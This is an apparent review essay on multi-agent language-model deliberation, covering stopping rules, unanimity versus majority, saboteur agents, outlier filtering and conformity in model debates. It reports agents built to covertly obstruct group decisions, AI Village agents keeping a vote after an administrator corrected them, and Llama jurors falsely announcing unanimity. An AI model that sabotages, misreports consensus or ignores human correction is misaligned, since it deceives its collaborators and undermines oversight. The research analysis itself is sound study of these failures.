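Ruan and colleagues constructed a version of their number-sequence example in which a two-thirds majority for 17 becomes a two-thirds majority for 13 one round later. The example doesn't show how often majorities reverse, but they also measured how often a model changed its answer after seeing another model's reasoning. Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers on MMLU and 70 of 90 on competition mathematics problems. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed 1 and 10, respectively. Early agreement is probably much less stable among weak models, or in groups that mix weak and strong ones.

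After each group had decided, Kaesberg and colleagues showed each agent the final answer and asked whether it agreed. When agents saw only the answer, about 20% disagreed on most of the tests, and about 70% disagreed on StrategyQA. When they could also see the discussion, only about 10% disagreed. Changed answers were more often worse than better. So an agent's agreement may depend heavily on seeing the discussion, and an agent that withdraws its agreement isn't necessarily correcting a mistake.

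Aegean, the protocol that Ruan and colleagues designed, treats agreement as stable only if it lasts. It works like this:

1. A coordinating program sends the problem to every agent and collects their answers.
2. It sends the collected answers and reasoning back to the agents, and each agent writes a revised answer.
3. It checks whether enough agents gave the same answer. By default this means two out of three.
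4. If the same answer has enough support in two consecutive rounds, the program adopts it. If a different answer takes over, the count starts again at one.

On school-level mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues found that agents reached 85% accuracy when they stopped at the first agreement and about 98% when they had to agree for two consecutive rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further.

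The proof that the protocol's answers never get worse from round to round assumes that an agent that reads several answers will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. That is a strong assumption even in mathematics. The proof doesn't apply to a choice between opening hours and a cash reserve, because the agents have no shared scale for ranking budgets. The two-round test would still show that the agents' positions had stopped changing, but this might be because the agents were repeating themselves.

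### Not waiting for the slowest agent

Aegean also saves time within each round. Most systems wait for every agent to finish before they check for agreement, so each round takes as long as its slowest agent. In a group of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, the fastest model took 2.5 seconds per round on MMLU and the slowest took 45 seconds. On competition mathematics, the times were 6 and 371 seconds. Dropping the slow model in advance wouldn't solve this, because different models were slowest on different questions.

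Aegean checks for agreement as each answer arrives and cancels the remaining agents once their answers can't affect the result. With three commercial models, Ruan and colleagues cut the average time from 57 seconds to 14 on MMLU and from 544 seconds to 199 on olympiad problems. Across all tests, Aegean was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as a system that waits for every agent, and its accuracy was within 2.5 points of that system's. The largest speed-ups came when the servers were overloaded. Some of the time saved came from holding fewer rounds.

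A group under a unanimity rule can save time by stopping when its positions settle, but it can't skip its slowest member, since that member might refuse. Skipping is riskier when agents have different values. If two of three agents agree on the answer to an arithmetic problem, the third is unlikely to add much. But if the agents for hours and repairs agree on a budget, the reserve agent is the one most likely to object, and the group could miss that objection by cancelling its reply.

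### How people bargain under each rule

Unlike the question-answering tests, experiments with people involve participants who want different things. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013), groups of three students divided £20. The computer picked one player at random to propose a division, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the players tried again. Some groups needed two votes to pass a proposal, and others needed all three.

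A higher threshold makes failure more likely even if nobody votes differently. Miller and Vanberg tested whether people also vote differently, and found that players were more likely to reject offers under unanimity. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's argument about holdouts, which suggests that people will reject more when nobody can do without their consent. People might instead have rejected less, to avoid being the only one blocking a deal. Groups also took longer to agree under unanimity. They divided the money more equally, and everyone received a share.

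A second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, added groups of seven and halved the money after each failure. These are the shares of first-round proposals that would have passed:

| Group size | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 74% |
| 7 | 75% | 67% |

Under unanimity, about one three-person group in four lost half its money to delay, compared with one in eight under majority rule. Unanimity didn't add more delay in larger groups than in smaller ones, although Miller and Vanberg had expected it to. The evidence isn't very strong, because there were only eight sessions and the effect of unanimity was marginally significant after they allowed for differences between sessions.

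The gap between the rules is smaller than it would have been if people had made the same proposals under both. Suppose a proposer always votes for its own proposal and the other two players each accept independently with the same probability. That probability would have to be about 0.65 for 88% of proposals to pass under majority rule. Only 43% would then pass under unanimity, compared with the actual 74%. Proposers probably narrowed the gap by adapting their offers. Under majority rule they often offered one player nothing, but under unanimity they had to offer everyone something. GPT-4.1 rarely adapted this way in Ali's games.

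Unanimity also prolongs discussion before a proposal. In the experiment *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make an offer. Groups under unanimity still talked longer than groups under majority rule.

Juries fall between these bargainers and the question-answering agents, because jurors are trying to establish what happened but may have different standards of proof. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in *Inside the Jury*, showed mock jurors a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial and had them deliberate in groups of 12. Each jury needed either eight, ten or all 12 votes for a verdict. The juries that needed more votes deliberated for longer. Those that needed only eight tended to vote earlier and to stop soon after reaching eight, and jurors in the minority spoke less. In the juries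 that needed unanimity, jurors were still correcting one another's mistakes after eight of them had agreed. Some of the extra time was therefore useful, whereas in the tests with Llama 3 unanimity added time but no accuracy.

### What a round cap hides

When a discussion reaches the round cap without agreement, we know only that agreement would have taken longer, if it came at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Kaesberg's figures list these discussions under round 5, together with those that agreed in that round. Under unanimity, the combined group was at most 4.2% of all discussions, which limits the error, but even a few can affect an average. On MMLU with the smaller model, the group was 2.7% of discussions. If all of them had needed 20 rounds, the average would have been 2.1 rounds instead of 1.7.

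Comparing the length of deliberation under different rules is much harder when many groups fail to agree. Suppose 100 groups deliberate under each of two rules, with a cap of ten rounds. Under majority rule, 95 groups agree, after four rounds on average. Under unanimity, only the 50 with the easiest questions agree, after three rounds on average. If a researcher averages only the groups that agreed, unanimity appears to be faster. Counting each failed group as ten rounds gives averages of 4.3 for majority and 6.5 for unanimity, but these depend on the cap. With a cap of 20 rounds and no further agreements, the unanimity average would be 11.5.

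Real juries show the same selection effect. Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017), in *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, studied civil juries in Oregon and California, where three quarters of the jurors can decide a case. On average, juries that ended in full agreement deliberated for the shortest time, and those that split around 60–40 or 70–30 took the longest. The unanimous juries probably had the clearest cases, so their short deliberations are not good evidence that unanimity is quick to reach. A few juries also took far longer than the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how long a typical jury deliberates.

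Stopping early leaves a different gap in the record. Most of those juries stopped before everyone agreed, so nobody knows how long the remaining jurors would have held out. Likewise, when a program stops as soon as two of three agents agree, the record doesn't show whether or when the third would have agreed.

A cap can also distort the measured quality of decisions, because the program must return an answer even when the group hasn't decided. When a voting group in these experiments reached the cap, the program used the first agent's answer, according to the paper and one passage in the thesis. Another passage in the thesis describes it as using the last agent's. This mattered most for approval voting, because agents tended to approve nearly everything and tie. With the larger model on MMLU, 89% of approval votes ran to the fifth round. Approval voting scored 50.2%, compared with 72.5% to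 75.5% for the other voting rules and 72.7% for a single agent. Its score mostly reflects the fallback answer and is weak evidence of how well approval voting chooses between answers.

A study of decision rules can avoid most of these problems by reporting the share of groups that had agreed by the end of each round, as the thesis nearly does, and separately the share that had not agreed by the cap. Those figures stay correct whatever the cap is, and a reader can see whether the share in agreement was still rising when the program stopped. If it was, more rounds might have helped, but if it had been flat for many rounds, the remaining groups were probably deadlocked.

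The study should also report the number of tokens used (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes), because rounds are a poor measure of effort. In the tests by Ruan and colleagues, Aegean's agents wrote about 3,300 tokens per MMLU question and 65,000 per olympiad problem. Clock time also depends on how busy the servers are. Kaesberg estimates that consensus took about five times as long as a single agent reasoning step by step, and voting about 15 times as long, but warns that these times include waiting in a queue.

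Researchers would have to tell agents the rule and run each threshold separately to find out whether agents with different values hold out for more when they have a veto. Miller and Vanberg's players behaved differently when they knew that everyone had a veto. The sample prompt that Kaesberg and colleagues published doesn't mention the threshold, so their agents may not have known which rule they were under. Researchers could instead run each discussion once, up to the cap, record every agent's position in each round, and work out afterwards when each threshold would have been met. This would take fewer runs and isolate the arithmetic effect of the threshold, but it would miss any change in behaviour.

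## How one agent can stall a group

A vote count shows how many agents refused a proposal but not why. Suppose only the library's reserve agent rejects a budget that puts $15,000 in reserve. Its prompt may require at least $20,000, so the budget conflicts with its values. It may be willing to accept $15,000 but hope to get more by refusing. It may have misread $15,000 as $1,500. Or someone may have secretly told it to block every budget.

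Under a unanimity rule, each of the four refusals stops the budget, but they call for different responses. A larger reserve would satisfy an agent whose values require it, but it might encourage a bargainer to ask for more. It would not correct a misreading, and no budget would satisfy a saboteur.

New proposals may be easier to stall than revisions to existing arrangements. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) studied a sample of working papers from the Antarctic Treaty system, whose member countries decide by consensus. They found that on first submission, members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements but only 38% of new proposals. One reason may be that a member content with the way things are can easily stall something new, but new proposals may also be more controversial.

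### Telling the four apart

The other agents can test for a saboteur by giving the blocking agent what it asks for. If the next budget puts $20,000 in reserve, an agent whose prompt requires $20,000 should accept it, while a saboteur will find a new objection. A bargainer that asked for $20,000 may also accept. To distinguish the bargainer from the agent with a firm requirement, the others would have to keep the offer at $15,000 and make it final, at which point the bargainer should give in.

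A developer can also run the same vote again. If the agent votes differently on the same text, its refusal was probably an error. The four motives predict roughly these responses:

| Reason for refusing | The offer meets its demand | The offer stays the same and is final | The developer reruns the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its values rule the proposal out | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| It wants concessions | Accepts or asks for more | Accepts | Usually refuses |
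| It has malfunctioned | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | May change its vote |
| It wants no agreement | Finds a new objection | Refuses | Refuses |

None of these tests is conclusive. An agent may misread the same figure every time, and a language model may drop a real objection because every other agent disagrees.

It is much easier to tell why an agent refused an offer when the researcher knows what each agent stands to gain. In Ali's bargaining games, a voter that refused an offer worse than no deal was following its instructions. Refusing an offer better than no deal would have been a mistake or sabotage, because there was no later offer to wait for.

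Most agents have no table of payoffs to inspect, but they do give reasons for their votes. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes comparing those reasons with the votes. If agents describe a case the same way and still vote differently, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and a person should decide. If their descriptions differ too, one of them may have misread the case, and the group should look for more information.

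Wawer and Chudziak tried this on 600 social media posts. Five agents on the same model, with prompts that stressed different concerns such as harm or free expression, voted to keep or remove each post. Where the agents disagreed, human raters had tended to disagree too, which suggests that the agents' disagreements were often about something real. But whether the agents reasoned alike made little difference. When their votes differed, human disagreement averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 if their reasoning was similar and 0.75 if it was not. The proposal is sensible, but these results are only weak evidence that it can separate a conflict of values from a misreading.

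### Saboteurs and hard bargainers

A saboteur with a good cover story may be impossible to identify from a single vote, but its record can reveal it. Sarker and colleagues had the same five parties play 20 of their project games in a row. In the main version, two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum and to concede only when the others seemed unlikely to offer more. The fifth party was the saboteur, whose public reasons had to fit its cover story.

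After each game, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness. One of the three rating methods used five signs of obstruction, all of them visible in the public record:

- the party votes no when a deal fails by a single vote;
- it rejects deals that the rest of the group would have passed;
- other parties seldom accept its proposals;
- its own proposals often fail by a single vote;
- its votes contradict its stated priorities.

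By the fifth game, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 82.5–100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. However, Gemini agents using the five signs rated an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. The saboteur was easier to catch than it might be elsewhere, because there was only one and it kept the same identity for all 20 games.

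Identifying the saboteur did little to end the deadlocks. Without trust ratings, groups running on Gemini reached a deal in 47% of games and groups running on Grok in 41.5%, although every game had at least eight possible deals that all four honest parties could accept. With ratings but no advice on how to use them, neither model did significantly better. Much of the blocking came from the hard bargainers. Before the ratings were introduced, they rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the deals that exceeded their minimums.

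A deal needed four votes out of five, so once the saboteur was certain to refuse, the other four had to agree unanimously. In about 90% of the games that Gemini's groups failed to settle despite having ratings, at least one deal that every honest party could have accepted failed because a hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer usually knew which party was the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that this made its own vote decisive.

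Explicit advice on how to use the ratings helped Grok, by as much as 23 percentage points in a version with one hard bargainer. The advice couldn't have helped under a true unanimity rule, because a saboteur keeps its veto even after everyone has identified it. The group would need a way to exclude the saboteur or override its vote.

Long standoffs may also be a weakness of particular models. Without ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of the same games, and it rarely accepted less than its minimum to do so. Requiring only four of the five parties to agree was enough to keep one saboteur from blocking a deal, when the honest parties reached agreement in time.

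The agent that casts the blocking vote may not be the one that caused the problem. In the older project games by Abdelnabi and colleagues, some parties were instructed to be greedy. Their demands could make proposed deals worse for the project's funder, which had a veto, and so make agreement less likely. If the funder then rejected a deal, a vote count would record it as the blocker. A deadlock can even arise in a group with no bargainer or saboteur, if the prompt writer gives honest agents incompatible acceptance criteria, as in *Your Token Is Gone*.

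### When agents mistake a malfunction for sabotage

A malfunctioning agent can stall a group without voting. In the standard programs that Ruan and colleagues describe, the other agents can get stuck waiting for a reply that never arrives. A time limit solves this only if the designer has also decided whether a missing vote counts as a refusal.

Other agents may mistake a malfunction for sabotage. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents running on different models work together. In one project, the agents built a game, and a daily die roll could secretly make any of them a saboteur. When one agent, Claude Code, had a technical failure, the others voted it out. An administrator told them the next day that the failure had been real, but they let the vote stand, and one of them recorded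 in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have platform problems. The group also voted out GPT-5 after another agent interpreted the uneven indentation in its code as a hidden message.

The agents in the Village convicted two members on poor evidence, and in one case they kept their verdict after a person with better information corrected them. The Village had no unanimity rule, and the game gave the agents a reason to be suspicious, but the case still shows the risk of letting a group expel any member it believes is obstructing it.

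### Twelve jurors who would not move

A majority can stall a group by refusing to change, just as a holdout can. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit an 18-year-old accused of stabbing his father to death. Twelve agents each received the persona of a juror from the film, with an occupation, biases, a way of speaking and arguments to raise. They also received eight pieces of evidence and the judge's instruction that the verdict must be unanimous.

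Each jury ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout, both of which are now old models. Another model chose who spoke next, and the program collected votes after every 12 turns. There were three conditions:

- In the baseline, eleven personas included a starting vote of guilty and one a starting vote of not guilty.
- In the second condition, Ersoz removed the starting votes, and the jurors formed their own first opinions.
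- In the "open-minded" condition, the jurors had starting votes and an added instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and change position if a counter-argument was sound.

Ersoz ran each condition three times with each model, which gave 18 runs. Seventeen ended in a hung jury, meaning that the jurors never reached a unanimous verdict:

| Model | Condition | Hung juries | Vote changes per run | Turns per run |
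|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | No starting vote | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | Open-minded | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Baseline | 3 of 3 | 2.0 | 60 |
| Llama-4-Scout | No starting vote | 2 of 3 | 3.3 | 61 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Open-minded | 3 of 3 | 6.0 | 72 |

The only verdict was an acquittal by a Llama jury without starting votes, and even this did not repeat the plot of the film. Acquittal from an 11–1 start takes at least eleven vote changes. This jury became unanimous after only six, so at most six jurors can have favoured conviction at the first vote. The three Llama juries in the open-minded condition made five, five and eight changes.

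The program ended a run after three consecutive votes without a change. If no juror changed their vote, a run could therefore end after 36 of the 150 turns allowed, when each juror had spoken three times on average. Ersoz describes the agents as "genuinely refusing to be persuaded", and three unchanged votes are fair evidence of a deadlock, but some of these juries might have changed their votes later.

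Both sides stalled the group by refusing to move, and the dissenter stands out only because it was alone. In all 12 runs with starting votes, the first vote was 11–1, as assigned. A conviction needed one more vote, and an acquittal needed eleven more. The dissenter kept raising doubts about the evidence, and the other jurors cited the same evidence but rarely responded to one another's arguments. Under a rule requiring eleven votes, all 12 juries would have convicted at the first vote, even though the film presents the case as full of reasonable doubt.

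Some of the majority's stubbornness came from the personas. One describes a juror as absolutely certain that the defendant is guilty, and another describes a bigot who has no interest in evidence. These traits remained when the starting votes were removed. An agent that stays in character will be hard to persuade, and in that respect these jurors are more like agents with different values than agents that have failed to follow an argument.

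Other work suggests that such stubbornness also occurs outside this film. In transcripts from *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), groups of advisers tended to strengthen their initial leanings through discussion, while individual attitudes changed little. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors' early impressions were hard to shift, but it doesn't include group discussion, so it doesn't test whether hung juries are common.

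Ersoz attributes the difference between the two models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of alignment training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o had more of this training and learned to stick to a position once it had stated one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the two models come from different companies and also differ in size, design and training data, and OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. With three runs per condition, even the size of the difference is uncertain. A proper test would compare versions of one model that had received different amounts of this training.

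Agents in the experiment also sometimes announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, which could hide a deadlock. This happened particularly with agents running on Llama, often led by the foreman, and a few agents wrote "THE END". A program that relied on the foreman's announcement would have recorded verdicts that the jurors never reached, so the program should count the votes itself.

### One saboteur among agents with no stake

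Unlike the jurors, the agents in the number-choosing game by Berdoz and colleagues had no positions to defend. Yet even without a saboteur, their success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, and ran each combination 25 times. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. The groups failed mainly by running out of time, and the saboteurs almost never got the honest agents to settle on an invalid number.

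One saboteur could not have stalled the group by voting. Stopping the game took only about two thirds of the votes, so in a group of nine, six of the eight honest agents could end it on their own. But all eight also had to hold the same number, and the saboteur could keep them from agreeing by proposing new numbers and giving plausible reasons for them. The vote became an obstacle only with three or four saboteurs, when the threshold rose to eight and every honest agent had to vote to stop.

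Suspicion alone made groups less likely to succeed. In groups with no saboteurs, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention possible saboteurs and in 59.1% when it warned of them, and the warned groups took about twice as long to agree. This comparison may overstate the effect of the warning, because the prompt without it told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. The warned agents also received inconsistent instructions. One line said that all agents had to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter line would have kept waiting for a saboteur to agree.

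The games by Sarker and colleagues also support this. When an offer exceeded an agent's own minimum, the agent was 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a party it trusted than from a party it distrusted. Most of the distrusted proposers were saboteurs, but a saboteur can propose an acceptable deal, and refusing it deprives the group of an agreement.

### Filtering out extreme positions

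*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* offers a remedy for the number-choosing game. It uses a similar game with 15 honest agents on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and again the agents often failed to agree. With six saboteurs, allowing more rounds didn't help. The honest agents failed to agree in all 30 trials, 10 each at 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

The remedy is a filter that runs before each agent sees the others' proposals. If there are B saboteurs, the program sorts the proposed numbers and removes the B lowest and the B highest. Each agent then chooses its next number using only those that remain. At the standard setting for randomness, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two saboteurs and from 30% to 100% with four, in 10 trials each.

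The filter also worked when the program overestimated the number of saboteurs. With no saboteurs, removing the six lowest and six highest proposals raised success from 60% to 100%. Applied to all 15 proposals, this leaves only the middle three. Agents that see nearly the same three numbers and don't care which one they choose have little reason to disagree.

These saboteurs were easy to filter out because they were told to push towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* acknowledges that a saboteur could escape the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

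A more serious problem arises if the extreme proposal is sincere. Suppose ten agents are deciding how much of the library's budget to keep in reserve. Nine propose between $8,000 and $12,000, and the tenth proposes $30,000 because it represents the staff who would lose their jobs in a bad year. A filter that removes the highest and the lowest proposal will remove the $30,000 every time. The other agents will probably settle near $10,000 without seeing the tenth agent's figure.

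If the tenth agent still has a veto, it can reject the result, and the filter has only made its refusal more surprising. If the program ignores that agent's vote as well, the group is using a nine-out-of-ten rule instead of unanimity, and the program chooses whom to leave out by how unusual their position is. A designer might have good reasons to want a lower threshold, but adopting one openly would be more honest and would keep the tenth agent's objection on the record.

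The filter's success depended on the agents having no stake in which number the group chose. An honest agent whose number was discarded lost nothing and could adopt another. The filter also needs positions that can be sorted from low to high. It could discard extreme proposals for the size of the reserve, but there is no obvious way to tell which of several objections to closing a branch library is the most extreme.

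Discarding minority positions can do harm even when a question has a right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 group discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, on tasks that included medicine, finance, coding and ethics. The groups often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures overall, and it made this kind of suppression more common. Premature agreement occurred in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the successful ones.

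Pitre and colleagues could count these losses because they knew the correct answers. When agents disagree about values, nobody can check afterwards whether the minority was right, so a filter that removed legitimate objections could appear to work perfectly. In such groups, it would be safer for the filter to leave unusual positions in the discussion and flag them for a person to examine.

### Stubborn agents in a large population

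*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found that stubborn agents prevented agreement without winning many others over. Models of human opinion often predict instead that a small minority that never changes its mind will pull everyone else towards it.

Dhayalkar first measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revised their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's estimate. Dhayalkar then derived an updating rule for each model and used these rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard one random neighbour's estimate. The claims included a true statement (water expands when it freezes), two common myths and an uncertain statement. Stubborn agents always stayed 95% confident that the claim was true.

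Dhayalkar gives the share of simulated runs that reached consensus for six of the models:

| Model | No stubborn agents | 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |

The stubborn agents changed the population's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points. Dhayalkar concludes that such agents split a population rather than win it over.

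Part of this result may come from how consensus was measured. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence fell below 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the measure includes the stubborn agents, and the other 90% of the population all have the same confidence. The standard deviation is then 0.3 times the distance between the two groups, so a run fails if they are more than 0.4 apart. This happens if the majority settles below 0.55, even though everyone in the majority agrees.

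The pattern across models fits this explanation. In the four models with the largest falls, populations generally rejected the myths, which left them far from the stubborn agents' 0.95. Populations of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B usually came to believe the myths, so they ended up close to the stubborn agents and still counted as agreeing. The explanation fits Llama less well, because none of its runs reached consensus, even on the true claim, where its agents tended to become confident and should have ended near the stubborn minority. Llama's stubborn agents may really have kept the others from agreeing with each other.

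Dhayalkar's test for polarisation can't show whether the stubborn 10% divided the other agents or merely refused to join them. It requires more than 20% of the population at each end of the scale, and the stubborn agents are too few to meet that threshold alone. Measuring the spread among only the agents that were free to change would distinguish the two cases.

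## Agents that change position, by persuasion or conformity

When one agent refuses a proposal that the others accept, the group can amend the proposal or wait for the agent to change its vote. Both are forms of accommodation, meaning agreement by concession. In the second case, the library's reserve agent might stop asking for $20,000 and accept the unchanged budget, which has $15,000 in reserve.

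The vote doesn't show why the agent changed its position. The other agents may have persuaded it, for example by pointing out that the library's insurance covers some of the losses it feared. Or it may have conformed, meaning it changed its position because the others disagreed with it. The managers included this agent to represent the case for caution. If it gives way whenever it is outnumbered, they get a unanimous budget in which nobody has defended caution.

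### A thousand everyday dilemmas

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) measured how often agents change position on moral questions. It used the 1,000 posts from early 2025 that most divided commenters on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The agents could choose from five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to judge.

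The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They had no personas or assigned values, so differences in their training probably caused most of their disagreements. Under the prompt, finding the correct verdict came first, and agents could change their verdict but not just to reach consensus. A debate ended when all the agents agreed or after four rounds, which amounts to a unanimity rule with a round cap.

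In the parallel format, two agents wrote their verdicts and explanations at the same time, read each other's, and answered again. The last column below gives the share of all dilemmas in which each agent changed its first verdict:

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
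| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(These figures don't fit together perfectly. The shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, and Gemini's 41.2% is higher than the number of late agreements would suggest. The contrast between the models is too large for this to matter much.)

When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first, they eventually agreed about 72% of the time, and Claude was nearly always the one that changed its verdict. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 debates. This gave GPT-4.1 much influence over the results. It began by blaming the other party in 79–85% of dilemmas, compared with 51–56% for Claude and Gemini, and the final verdicts in its debates mostly resembled its opening ones. Under a unanimity rule, an agent that rarely changes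 its verdict can largely determine what the group agrees on, whether or not its arguments are better.

An agent that readily changes its verdict doesn't always make agreement easier. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more often than any other model tested, but 28–31% of its debates never reached agreement, compared with 8–15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model often changed its verdict without ending up with the same verdict as the other agent.

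### Who speaks first decides who yields

In the sequential format, the second agent reads the first agent's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the opening round in nearly 90% of debates. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed in only about 40%. The two agreed 66% of the time when they answered separately, so Claude may have looked for reasons to differ. Gemini agreed with either of the others about 90% of the time when it spoke second.

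With three agents speaking in turn, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the agents ended up blaming the other party in over 70% of debates. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all these debates to separate inertia, an agent's tendency to repeat its earlier position, from conformity. The model gives each possible verdict v a score:

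score(v) = θ + φ + α·(1 if the agent chose v last round, otherwise 0) + γ_prev·(times other agents chose v in earlier rounds) + γ_within·(agents that have already chosen v this round)

The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score, so each term multiplies the odds. The terms mean the following:

- θ is the agent's general leaning towards a verdict, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to blame the other party.
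- φ is how strongly the dilemma itself favours a verdict, whichever model is judging.
- α is inertia.
- γ_prev is conformity to verdicts from earlier rounds.
- γ_within is conformity to verdicts from earlier in the same round. It drops out of the parallel format, where nobody speaks first.

These are the estimates, expressed as the number by which each term multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | The agent chose it last round | Each time another agent chose it in an earlier round | Each agent that has chosen it this round |
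|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose only two verdicts, A and B, are plausible and neither starts with an advantage. Suppose also that GPT-4.1 chose A in the first round and the other agent chose B. In the parallel format, A then has a weight of 8.31 and B a weight of 1.30, so GPT-4.1 has a 14% probability of switching to B. In the sequential format, if the other agent repeats B just before GPT-4.1 speaks, B's weight becomes 1.30 × 9.20, or about 12, and the probability of switching rises to 59%. The same change in format raises the probability from 26% to 65% for Gemini and leaves it at about 25% for Claude.

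A designer can therefore change which agent yields by changing the speaking order. The exact estimates are less certain, because a version of the model in which inertia and conformity can reinforce each other fits the data better and lowers most of them. GPT-4.1 remains the most inert in that version.

The effect labeled conformity in this model could include persuasion, because every verdict came with an explanation. But if Claude's explanations were good enough to change GPT-4.1's mind, they should also have changed it in the parallel format, where GPT-4.1 read them one round later, and they rarely did. Whether GPT-4.1 had already committed to a verdict seems to have mattered more than what it read.

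In another test, the prompt said that reaching consensus was as important as being correct, and all three models changed their verdicts more often, especially GPT-4.1. By Sachdeva and van Nuenen's own figures, agreement became more common in two of the three pairs, although they write that it did not become more common. The share of debates that never reached agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% between GPT-4.1 and Claude, but rose slightly, to 12.9%, between Claude and Gemini. When the prompt told agents to put convincing their opponent first, these shares rose to between 15% and 24%.

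### Do the agents come to share values?

If agents persuade each other, both their verdicts and their reasons should become more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values the two shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. Two explanations with five values each score 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three.

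In debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the average score rose from 0.27–0.35 in the first round to 0.42–0.45 in the last, depending on the pair. In debates that never reached agreement, it rose only from 0.23–0.29 to 0.27–0.31. Claude and Gemini often took up values of personal liberty that GPT-4.1 had mentioned first.

We would expect this if the agents had persuaded each other, but also if an agent had switched its verdict for some other reason and then written a justification for the new one. Explanations of the same verdict tend to mention the same values, so an agent that merely copied a verdict would seem to have acquired the values behind it.

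There is also some evidence that the values an agent mentions have little effect on what it decides. When a prompt asked the agents to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that mentioned it rose from about 25% to 48%, but the agents' rates of changing verdicts and reaching agreement stayed about the same. A better test of persuasion would look at timing. If an agent began to mention the other's values one round before it changed its verdict, persuasion would be a more plausible explanation than if both changes happened in the same round.

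### Agents that fail to represent their assigned values

Agents may agree because they were never very different. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) studied this in 120 simulated policy debates, half about child welfare and half about housing. In each debate, three agents argued for three different policies, and seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies. Each evaluator was prompted to prioritise a value such as security, risk-taking or simplicity, but three of the seven were given security.

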